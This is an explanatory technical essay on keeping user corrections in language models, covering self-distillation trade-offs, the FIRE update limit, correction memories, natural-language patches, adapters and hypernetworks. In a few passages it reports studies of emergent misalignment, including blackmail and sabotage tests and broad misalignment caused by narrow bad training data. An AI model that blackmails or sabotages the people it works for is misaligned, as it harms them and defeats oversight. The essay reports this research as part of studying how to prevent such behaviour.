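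Reasoning in the training data can also have harmful side effects. In *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), fine-tuning on harmless logic problems with explanations increased misalignment by an average of 10 to 11 per cent on two safety tests. On a third test, three of four models got worse and the smallest improved. The explanations concerned logic rather than conduct, so these findings don't contradict Kutasov and colleagues' results. The evidence suggests that good reasons can help a model behave well in unfamiliar situations, but the strongest results come from one company's models and concern ethics. They don't establish that explaining a preference about emojis would make a model apply it in the right situations.

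### Learning the new behaviour and keeping the old

A larger change to the weights can make a correction more effective, but it can also damage other abilities. Zuin and colleagues measured this trade-off in 1,200 self-distillation training runs on Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral 3 3B. They measured the gain in accuracy on the new task (acquisition) and the average change on five general tests (retention). In most of the experiments, the self-teacher's prompt contained a correct solution rather than a critique.

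Three of the five tasks were ordinary: calling software tools, answering chemistry questions and following directions on a grid. The other two contradicted what the models had learned. One rotated the compass by 90 degrees, and the other put all arithmetic in base nine, where 12 − 4 = 7. The prompts didn't mention either convention.

The table shows acquisition and retention for Qwen in percentage points. Both self-distillation columns use forward KL, which puts the teacher's distribution first in the divergence. They also use the best setting for how closely the teacher follows the student.

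| Task | SFT | Self-distillation on the teacher's answers | Self-distillation on the student's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools | +25 / −3.4 | +28 / −2.3 | +27 / −1.7 |
| Chemistry | +36 / −5.7 | +33 / −0.8 | +36 / −2.4 |
| Grid directions | +72 / −7.7 | +61 / −1.6 | +54 / −0.6 |
| Rotated compass | +97 / −13.1 | +88 / −1.8 | +26 / −0.8 |
| Base nine | +59 / −7.9 | +51 / −2.8 | +34 / −3.3 |

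Models trained with SFT usually learned the most and forgot the most. Zuin and colleagues made 40 comparisons between SFT and self-distillation, across both models and both directions of the KL divergence. In 31 of them, no SFT run did at least as well as self-distillation on both learning and forgetting.

Whether the student trained on its own answers or the teacher's mattered mainly when the task contradicted its existing habits. For example, a student that still uses the ordinary compass rarely writes text that uses the rotated one, so training on its own answers gives it little practice with the new rule. Training on the teacher's answers raised acquisition on the contradictory tasks by a median of about 8 points and changed retention by less than 1 point.

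### Should the teacher stay frozen?

One version of SDPO moved the teacher's weights 1 per cent of the way towards the student's after each step. Zuin and colleagues compared a frozen teacher ($\alpha = 0$) with teachers that moved at rates, $\alpha$, of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25. Acquisition generally rose with $\alpha$ and then fell. For Qwen, a frozen teacher was close to the best choice on software tools and chemistry, but a moving one was necessary on the other three tasks. When all tasks had the same number of training steps, Qwen finished at or below its original accuracy on every task at the highest rate.

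The base-nine task suggests why a frozen teacher can be too limited. Among calculations that were correct in only one of the two bases, Zuin and colleagues measured the share written in base nine. The share was 18 per cent for the initial teacher, which had a full solution in its prompt. It was 7 per cent for a student trained with a frozen teacher and 89 per cent for a student trained with a moving teacher at $\alpha = 0.05$. A moving teacher can build on what the student has already learned. When the prompt contained only the final answer, the students' share stayed at 3 per cent or below for every value of $\alpha$, so a moving teacher had almost nothing to build on.

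The fastest update rate also lowered retention compared with a frozen teacher, by a median of 3.27 points for Ministral and 0.45 for Qwen. The best rate depended on the task and the model. This may explain why earlier studies disagree about frozen and moving teachers, since each tested only a few rates on its own tasks.

Zuin and colleagues then replaced the solution in Qwen's self-teacher prompt with written feedback on the student's answer. Either GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, or the student itself wrote the feedback. Both had the correct solution in their prompts, so the student had help finding its own errors. On chemistry, a frozen teacher worked best with either kind of feedback, and updating the teacher at the fastest rate again left the model worse than before training. On base-nine arithmetic with self-written feedback, acquisition peaked at $\alpha = 0.05$, compared with 0.25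 with the full solution. Feedback changes with the student's answers, which may be why it works better with a teacher that updates more slowly.

There are no full results for GPT-5 mini's feedback on the base-nine task, but early runs gained little, and the model had trouble accepting the convention. Gemma-4-12B, acting as the teacher, often questioned the base-nine solutions until the researchers added a statement that the solutions were correct. Such resistance would protect a model from a user's false correction, but it makes an unusual convention harder to teach.

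The direction of the KL divergence had the smallest effect on acquisition overall, and its effect on retention depended on the model. Forward KL reduced Qwen's retention by a median of half a point and slightly improved Ministral's. For Gemma on base-nine arithmetic, it reduced retention by more than 15 points.

Like other general benchmarks, the five retention tests don't measure how far a correction spreads. They would probably not show that a model now uses base nine for its users' household budgets.

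### Limiting the size of an update

*Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses the instability of self-distillation with a method called FIRE, which limits how strongly feedback can change the model at each token. An automatic checker first separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The model learns to repeat the correct answers through weighted SFT, and learns from feedback only on the incorrect ones.

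With $p(v)$ for the student's probability for token $v$, the limit at one position is

$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{1 - \sum_v p(v)^2}}{\max(1,\, \eta/\eta_0)},$$

where $\eta$ is the current learning rate and $\eta_0$ a chosen standard rate. The limit is small when the student is nearly certain of the next token and larger when it is unsure. The numerator is the square root of the trace of the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how spread out the student's probabilities are.

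If an update exceeds the limit, FIRE measures how much each part of the feedback, such as a critique, a hint or a reference answer, contributed to it by recomputing the teacher's probabilities without that part. It then reduces the influence of the parts that change the update most. If the update is still too large, FIRE moves the teacher's probabilities towards the student's until the update is within the limit.

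The earlier SDPO example with `range(1, n + 1)` illustrates this last step. The student gave the plus sign a probability of 0.60, the closing bracket 0.35 and everything else 0.05, while the teacher's probabilities were 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. If we treat "everything else" as one token and use the standard learning rate, the limit is 0.72 and the gradient with respect to the scores has length 1.09. FIRE therefore changes the teacher's probabilities to about 0.14, 0.80 and 0.06, which shrinks the gradient to 66 per cent of its length and keeps the direction of the correction the same.

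On three sets of maths problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 66.96 per cent with FIRE, 60.65 with standard self-distillation and 63.25 with the best of the other methods. FIRE also largely avoided the sudden shortening of answers that occurred with several of those methods. The figures come from three runs on parts of the test sets. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy and stability on the training tasks, which leaves open whether smaller updates also keep a correction within its scope.

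### What a developer can influence

More varied examples make a lesson spread further, whether the lesson is good or bad. When Kutasov and colleagues added more varied instructions to their safety training, along with descriptions of tools that were of no use for the tasks, the model improved somewhat faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment. For the emoji correction, a developer should vary the emails to the boss, but not the kind of recipient. Lampinen and colleagues found that adding reworded and reversed facts also helps with the inferences that fine-tuning misses.

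A stated purpose can change what a model learns even if the answers stay the same, as the security-course control suggests. In a related result, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on good behaviour reduced misalignment more when the behaviour followed an instruction to be ruthless. This is probably because good answers are less likely after such an instruction and so require a larger change to the model. However, a correction trained under one set of instructions may also affect behaviour under others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), earlier fine-tuning without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) made the effects of later fine-tuning under particular prompts spread more widely to other prompts.

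Contrast cases have the most direct support as a way to keep a correction narrow. Stephan and colleagues halved unwanted changes by adding C3PO's near-scope and out-of-scope examples to context distillation.

The evidence on distance from the original model is weaker, because Zuin and colleagues measured lost abilities rather than distance. When they allowed higher learning rates for Ministral, the best gain with forward KL and the teacher's answers rose from 42 to 56 points on grid directions, but the loss of general ability grew from 0.8 to 9.2 points. With the rotated compass, the gain rose from 32 to 76 points and the loss only from 0.4 to 2.8. Which layers training changes can also matter. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), unsafe behaviour spread further when training changed only earlier layers than when it changed only deeper ones, but the choice of layers made little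 difference for sycophancy.

Keeping the weights close to their original values doesn't guarantee a narrow correction either. In the simplified model, removing emojis only from the email to the boss required a weight change 2.3 times as large as removing them from both emails. Without contrast cases, a penalty on weight changes would therefore favour the broader rule.

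## Is it better to keep a correction as text than to train it in?

A correction can outlast a conversation without any change to the model's weights. A developer can save the emoji sentence and add it to the prompt of later conversations. The user can then read it, change "my boss" to "anyone at work", or delete it to bring back the old behaviour. The saved sentence also still works when a newer model replaces the current one.

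Training has other advantages. A trained model doesn't have to search for the relevant correction, and its prompts don't get longer as corrections accumulate. If each correction takes 12 tokens, 500 corrections add 6,000 tokens to every query unless only the relevant ones are included. Training can also pick up patterns that users find hard to state. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest this as a reason why learning from a simulated user's replies could work better than using a written description of the user's preferences. But a trained preference is harder to remove than a written one, because going back to a saved copy of the weights would also undo every other correction learned since.

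### Searching a memory of corrections

In *MemPrompt*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 a memory of past corrections. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and states how it understood it. When asked "What word is similar to good?", it answered "wood" and called this a homophone (a word that sounds the same).
2. The user corrects the interpretation by explaining that "similar to" means "with similar meaning". This doesn't require knowing the right answer.
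3. The program saves the question together with the correction.
4. For each new question, the program finds the closest match in the memory. If the match is close enough, it adds the saved correction to the prompt. The model then answers "What word is similar to surprised?" with "amazed".

In tests with simulated users, GPT-3 correctly identified what the user wanted on 37 per cent of questions about words without the memory and 98 per cent with it. Filling the prompt with as many recent corrections as would fit gave 80 per cent and cost about three times as much as using the memory. But on word puzzles such as anagrams, this simpler method did as well as the memory.

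In two other tests, GPT-3 judged whether people's behaviour was acceptable, and the feedback named the moral issue involved. Accuracy rose from 48.3 to 60.0 per cent when the feedback was one of ten categories, such as loyalty or harm, and from 34.4 to 45.2 per cent when it was a principle in free text.

The method assumes that similar questions need the same correction, which isn't always true. Someone might fill in a false time sheet, or tell their parents they are studying when they are at a party. Both involve lying to authority, but the descriptions have few words in common. Madaan and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict what correction a situation would need, then searched the memory for the closest correction. An ordinary similarity search reached only 38.5 per cent in the free-text test, so more than half of the gain depended on the better search.

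The search also found corrections that didn't apply. In one example, a person was pleased that an ex-girlfriend looked less pretty on Instagram than she used to. The relevant issue was judging people by their appearance, but the search found a correction about looking at someone's social media, and GPT-3 generated an approving answer.

A similarity search could make both kinds of mistake with the emoji correction. An email to the user's sister may look much like one to the boss, while a request that mentions only Dana may look quite different. But the program can record which correction it retrieved, so a developer can see where the mistake came from.

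### Revising moral judgments

In *Revision Transformers*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) used a similar memory to let users change a model's moral judgments. They argue that no single set of trained values can suit everyone, because values differ between people and cultures and change over time.

The program represents the question $q$ and every saved entry $r$ as embeddings, $e_q$ and $e_r$. From the collection of entries $\mathcal{R}$, it selects

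$$C(q) = \{\,r \in \mathcal{R} : \cos(e_r, e_q) > t\,\}.$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when they differ. The program takes the closest entry from $C(q)$ and places it before the question. If $C(q)$ is empty, the program reports that it found nothing relevant, and the user can add an entry. Users can also change or delete entries.

The experiment took moral questions from a large public collection and used the collection's training data in place of users' corrections. The table shows how often answers from T0, an older language model, matched the collection's verdicts.

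| Entries in the memory | Agreement (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 63 |
| 398,468 | 86 |
| 29,825, chosen because they helped on other questions | 86 |
| 32,912, including new entries for questions without a match | 91 |

A small part of the data was as useful as all of it, but nearly 30,000 corrections is still far more than one person would write. These results are therefore more relevant to a memory that a community shares than to one person's.

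Raising the threshold $t$ makes matches more relevant but leaves more questions without one, and close to 1 the memory has almost no effect. In the main experiment, $t$ was 0.875, and about 5,000 of the 40,000 test questions had no match. Lowering the threshold lets in irrelevant entries, which the model may or may not ignore. In one example, the entry "Aircrafts pollute the environment" changed T0's answer about whether aircraft are bad for the environment, but T0 still recommended flying as the fastest way to New York.

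Anyone who can edit the memory can reverse a judgment in it. Friedrich and colleagues therefore suggest that some values should be changeable only through an organised update of the weights.

### A learned test of when a correction applies

The natural-language patches in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* replace the similarity threshold with a trained component. Murty, Manning and colleagues wrote each patch as "If $c$, then $q$". For an input $x$, one component gives the probability $g(x,c)$ that the condition holds, and a second gives the output $I(x,q)$ if it does. Together with the original output $f(x)$, the result is

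$$g(x,c)\,I(x,q) + \bigl(1-g(x,c)\bigr)\,f(x).$$

Take the patch "If food is described as bomb, then food is good" and the review "The tacos were the bomb". Suppose the original model gives the review a 0.30 probability of being positive, the patch's output is 0.95 and $g$ is 0.90. The result is $0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.30 = 0.885$. For "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant", $g$ might be 0.02 and the original probability 0.10. If the patch's output is still 0.95, the result is only 0.117.

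The researchers trained both components once, on simple artificial patches and sentences. Some of these contained invented words, such as "wug", whose meaning changed from example to example, so the model could learn the meaning only from the patch. Developers could then add patches without further training.

One test used restaurant reviews that praised either the food or the service and criticised the other. Each patch specified which of the two should determine the label. Where a patch applied, the model gave the right label 79.6 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent without patches and 55.7 per cent with the patch simply added to the input. Where it didn't apply, 99.4 per cent of the labels stayed the same. The model, T5-large, dates from 2019 and was poor at following instructions in its input, so the gap between this method and adding the patch to the input might be smaller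 with current models.

In two other tests, fine-tuning needed more than 100 labelled examples to match the patches. With slang such as "bomb", 16 examples were enough, but fine-tuning then made the model worse at sentences that used the same words literally.

Patches can also apply too widely. Seven patches together raised a model's F1 score for recognising married couples in texts from 65.5 to 72.9 (F1 combines missed and false detections, and 100 is the best score). Used alone, six of the seven lowered the score. The estimates of $g$ were too high, so a single patch often took effect where it shouldn't. When all seven were available, the program used the one with the highest $g$, which was usually more suitable. Deleting a patch can therefore change where the others apply, so even corrections stored as separate sentences aren't fully independent.

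All three systems normally used only one saved correction per query. If "Dana is my boss" and the emoji sentence were separate entries, none could combine the two. Yoon and colleagues avoided this problem in 2026 by putting all of a user's stored preferences in the prompt, but this leaves the model to decide which ones apply. When models decide wrongly, an extra instruction in the prompt can help, whereas correcting a trained model would take another round of training and testing.

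A developer can also keep corrections as text first and train them in later. Madaan and colleagues expected a memory to hold corrections for weeks or months, until developers could use them to train the next version of the model.

### One adapter for each correction

A LoRA adapter that contains a single correction combines some advantages of text and training. It doesn't lengthen the prompt, and a developer can remove it. If the developer keeps the written correction with the adapter, people can still read what the adapter was meant to do.

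An adapter takes up much more space than a sentence. A rank-64 adapter for 100 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 52 million numbers, or 105 megabytes at two bytes per number, while the emoji sentence takes about 50 bytes. An adapter normally works only with the model it was trained for, so replacing the model means retraining every adapter.

When a user has many corrections, the developer has three main options:

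- Add all the adapters to the weights. Stephan and colleagues found that this worked for pairs, but left open whether it works for many.
- Select an adapter for each query. This needs a search or a trained selector, which can choose wrongly, as with stored text.
- Train one adapter on the examples for all the corrections. This saves space, but the developer can no longer remove one correction by itself.

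Whether adapters can be added safely depends partly on how similar their weight changes are. Suppose 20 adapters each change the weights by a vector of length 1. If the changes are all at right angles, their sum has length $\sqrt{20}$, about 4.5. If they all point in the same direction, it has length 20, and anything they have in common becomes 20 times as strong. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Merger* that adapters fine-tuned on different documents were nearly at right angles. That may help explain why adding two of Stephan and colleagues' adapters worked, although theirs contained corrections rather than documents.

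### Generating an adapter from a sentence

Training an adapter for each correction takes time and many examples. A hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network, can avoid this by turning text directly into an adapter. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) did this with descriptions of language tasks, using a kind of adapter that predates LoRA. Several research groups have since extended the idea to LoRA.

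*Doc-to-LoRA* trains its hypernetwork $H_\phi$ by context distillation on a large number of texts $c$. The original model's weights $\theta$ stay fixed, and training looks for

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[D\bigl[\pi_\theta(y \mid x, c),\; \pi_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\bigr]\Bigr],$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two distributions. After training, the hypernetwork produces an adapter $H_\phi(c)$ for a new text in a single pass.

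Other systems train or use the hypernetwork differently. *SHINE* (2026) first trains it to produce adapters that let the model reconstruct the text, then adapters that help the model answer questions about the text. *Parametric Skills* (2026) turns descriptions of skills into adapters. *Internalizer* (2026) shares most of the hypernetwork's weights between different language models, so adapting the hypernetwork to a new model takes little compute. A developer could then keep the corrections as text and generate new adapters whenever the model changes.

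*vSFT* (2026) applies hypernetworks to verbal feedback. An agent receives feedback from a supervisor while it works and updates its weights through generated adapters. People can store and edit the corrections as text, and the system turns them into weights only when needed.

This would remove much of the practical conflict between text and weights, but not the problem of scope. If a model with the emoji sentence in its prompt also drops emojis from emails to the user's sister, a hypernetwork trained with *Doc-to-LoRA*'s objective learns to reproduce that mistake. Contrast cases in its training data would help only if their target answers were right.

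Generated adapters may also be harder to combine. Yang and colleagues found that generated adapters for different documents resembled each other much more than fine-tuned ones did, so adding them could exaggerate what they share. They instead merged the hypernetwork's intermediate representations of the documents and generated one adapter of the usual size from the result. This consistently worked better than merging finished adapters. *LatentSkill* (2026) also reports that how well generated skills combine depends on how their weights align.

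### Seeing what a correction changed

Before a self-distillation update, a developer can look at the token advantages to see which words the feedback will make less likely, such as "Hey" when a user asks for a more formal email. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that the model will then be more formal when this user asks for help with work emails. But the advantages cover only the words in that one email, so they don't show whether "Hey" will also become rarer in messages to friends.

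After the update, no sentence in the weights states what the model has learned. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed a way to recover some of it by comparing a model before and after training:

1. Both models process 10,000 unrelated texts, mostly from the web. The researchers subtract the original model's activations from the trained model's at each of the first five tokens, in a middle layer, and average the differences over the texts.
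2. They translate the average difference into words by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments".
3. They add a multiple of the difference to the trained model's activations while it answers ordinary requests. A model trained to love cats responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with "a cozy cat coffee".
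4. An investigating agent based on GPT-5 receives these results, asks both models up to five questions and describes what the training was for. Another model grades the description from 1 to 5.

The researchers tested 33 narrowly trained models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The agent with the activation results identified the general purpose of the training for 91 per cent of the models, but got a grade of at least 4, which required specific details, for only 30 per cent. For an agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the activation results, the figures were 39 per cent and 1 per cent.

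For a model trained on false facts about baking, recognising the topic was enough for a grade of 2. Higher grades required identifying specific claims, such as the instruction to bake at 450 degrees. For the emoji correction, a comparable result might be "trained on workplace emails". This would alert someone who didn't know about the training, but the developer already knows the topic and needs to know whether the change is limited to the boss.

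The traces seem to come from overfitting. When the researchers removed the difference from the activations, three models became worse at predicting their training texts, and two became better at predicting unrelated ones. Training had apparently added something that suited every training example and then stayed present on every input. Training only on emails to the boss might have the same effect.

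Mixing unrelated text into the training data made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. Some models also learned the false facts less well, but the others still learned most of them. Broad training of the kind used for chat models left little or no trace. C3PO also mixes in unrelated prompts, to keep a correction narrow. The method might therefore find little in a model trained with C3PO, whether or not the correction had spread, but no one seems to have tested this.

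A developer therefore still has to compare the old and new models' answers, both on prompts the correction should affect and on similar prompts it shouldn't. Each prompt needs several runs because answers vary by chance. Later training can change the result, so the developer has to repeat the tests after each update. A memory of written corrections needs similar tests, because reading an entry doesn't show when the program will retrieve it or how the model will apply it.

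### Agreement in conversation and later conduct

Suppose a model comments on a colleague's presentation, and the user says the comment was true but humiliating. The model replies, "You're right. I'll be kinder from now on." This reply can influence the rest of the conversation because it is in the prompt. But the weights haven't changed, so unless a program saves the correction, the next conversation starts without it.

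Training on the conversation doesn't necessarily keep the promise either. SFT on the model's last reply would teach it to apologise after criticism. Song and colleagues found that rewarding a model for good answers after a critique didn't always improve its first answers. To keep the promise, the training has to change what the model writes before anyone criticises it.

Moral judgments in answer to questions are also weak evidence about conduct. The experiments with MemPrompt and Revision Transformers measured whether a model gave the expected verdict on a situation. A model can say that humiliating people is wrong and still write a humiliating comment when asked to review someone's work. Tests should therefore take place in new conversations, without the correction in the prompt, and give the model something to do:

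| Prompt in a new conversation | What the answer should show |
|---|---|
| "Write some feedback for Sam on his first presentation" | Honest criticism that doesn't humiliate Sam |
| "Tear my own draft apart. I want to find every flaw" | The same bluntness as before the correction |
| "Is it wrong to humiliate someone in public?" | The model's stated view, which says little about its conduct |

A model's disagreement with a correction also doesn't reliably predict whether training on it will work. The model may defend its comment throughout the conversation and still write kinder ones after ILF, because the training examples contain only the original request and the rewritten comment, not the argument.
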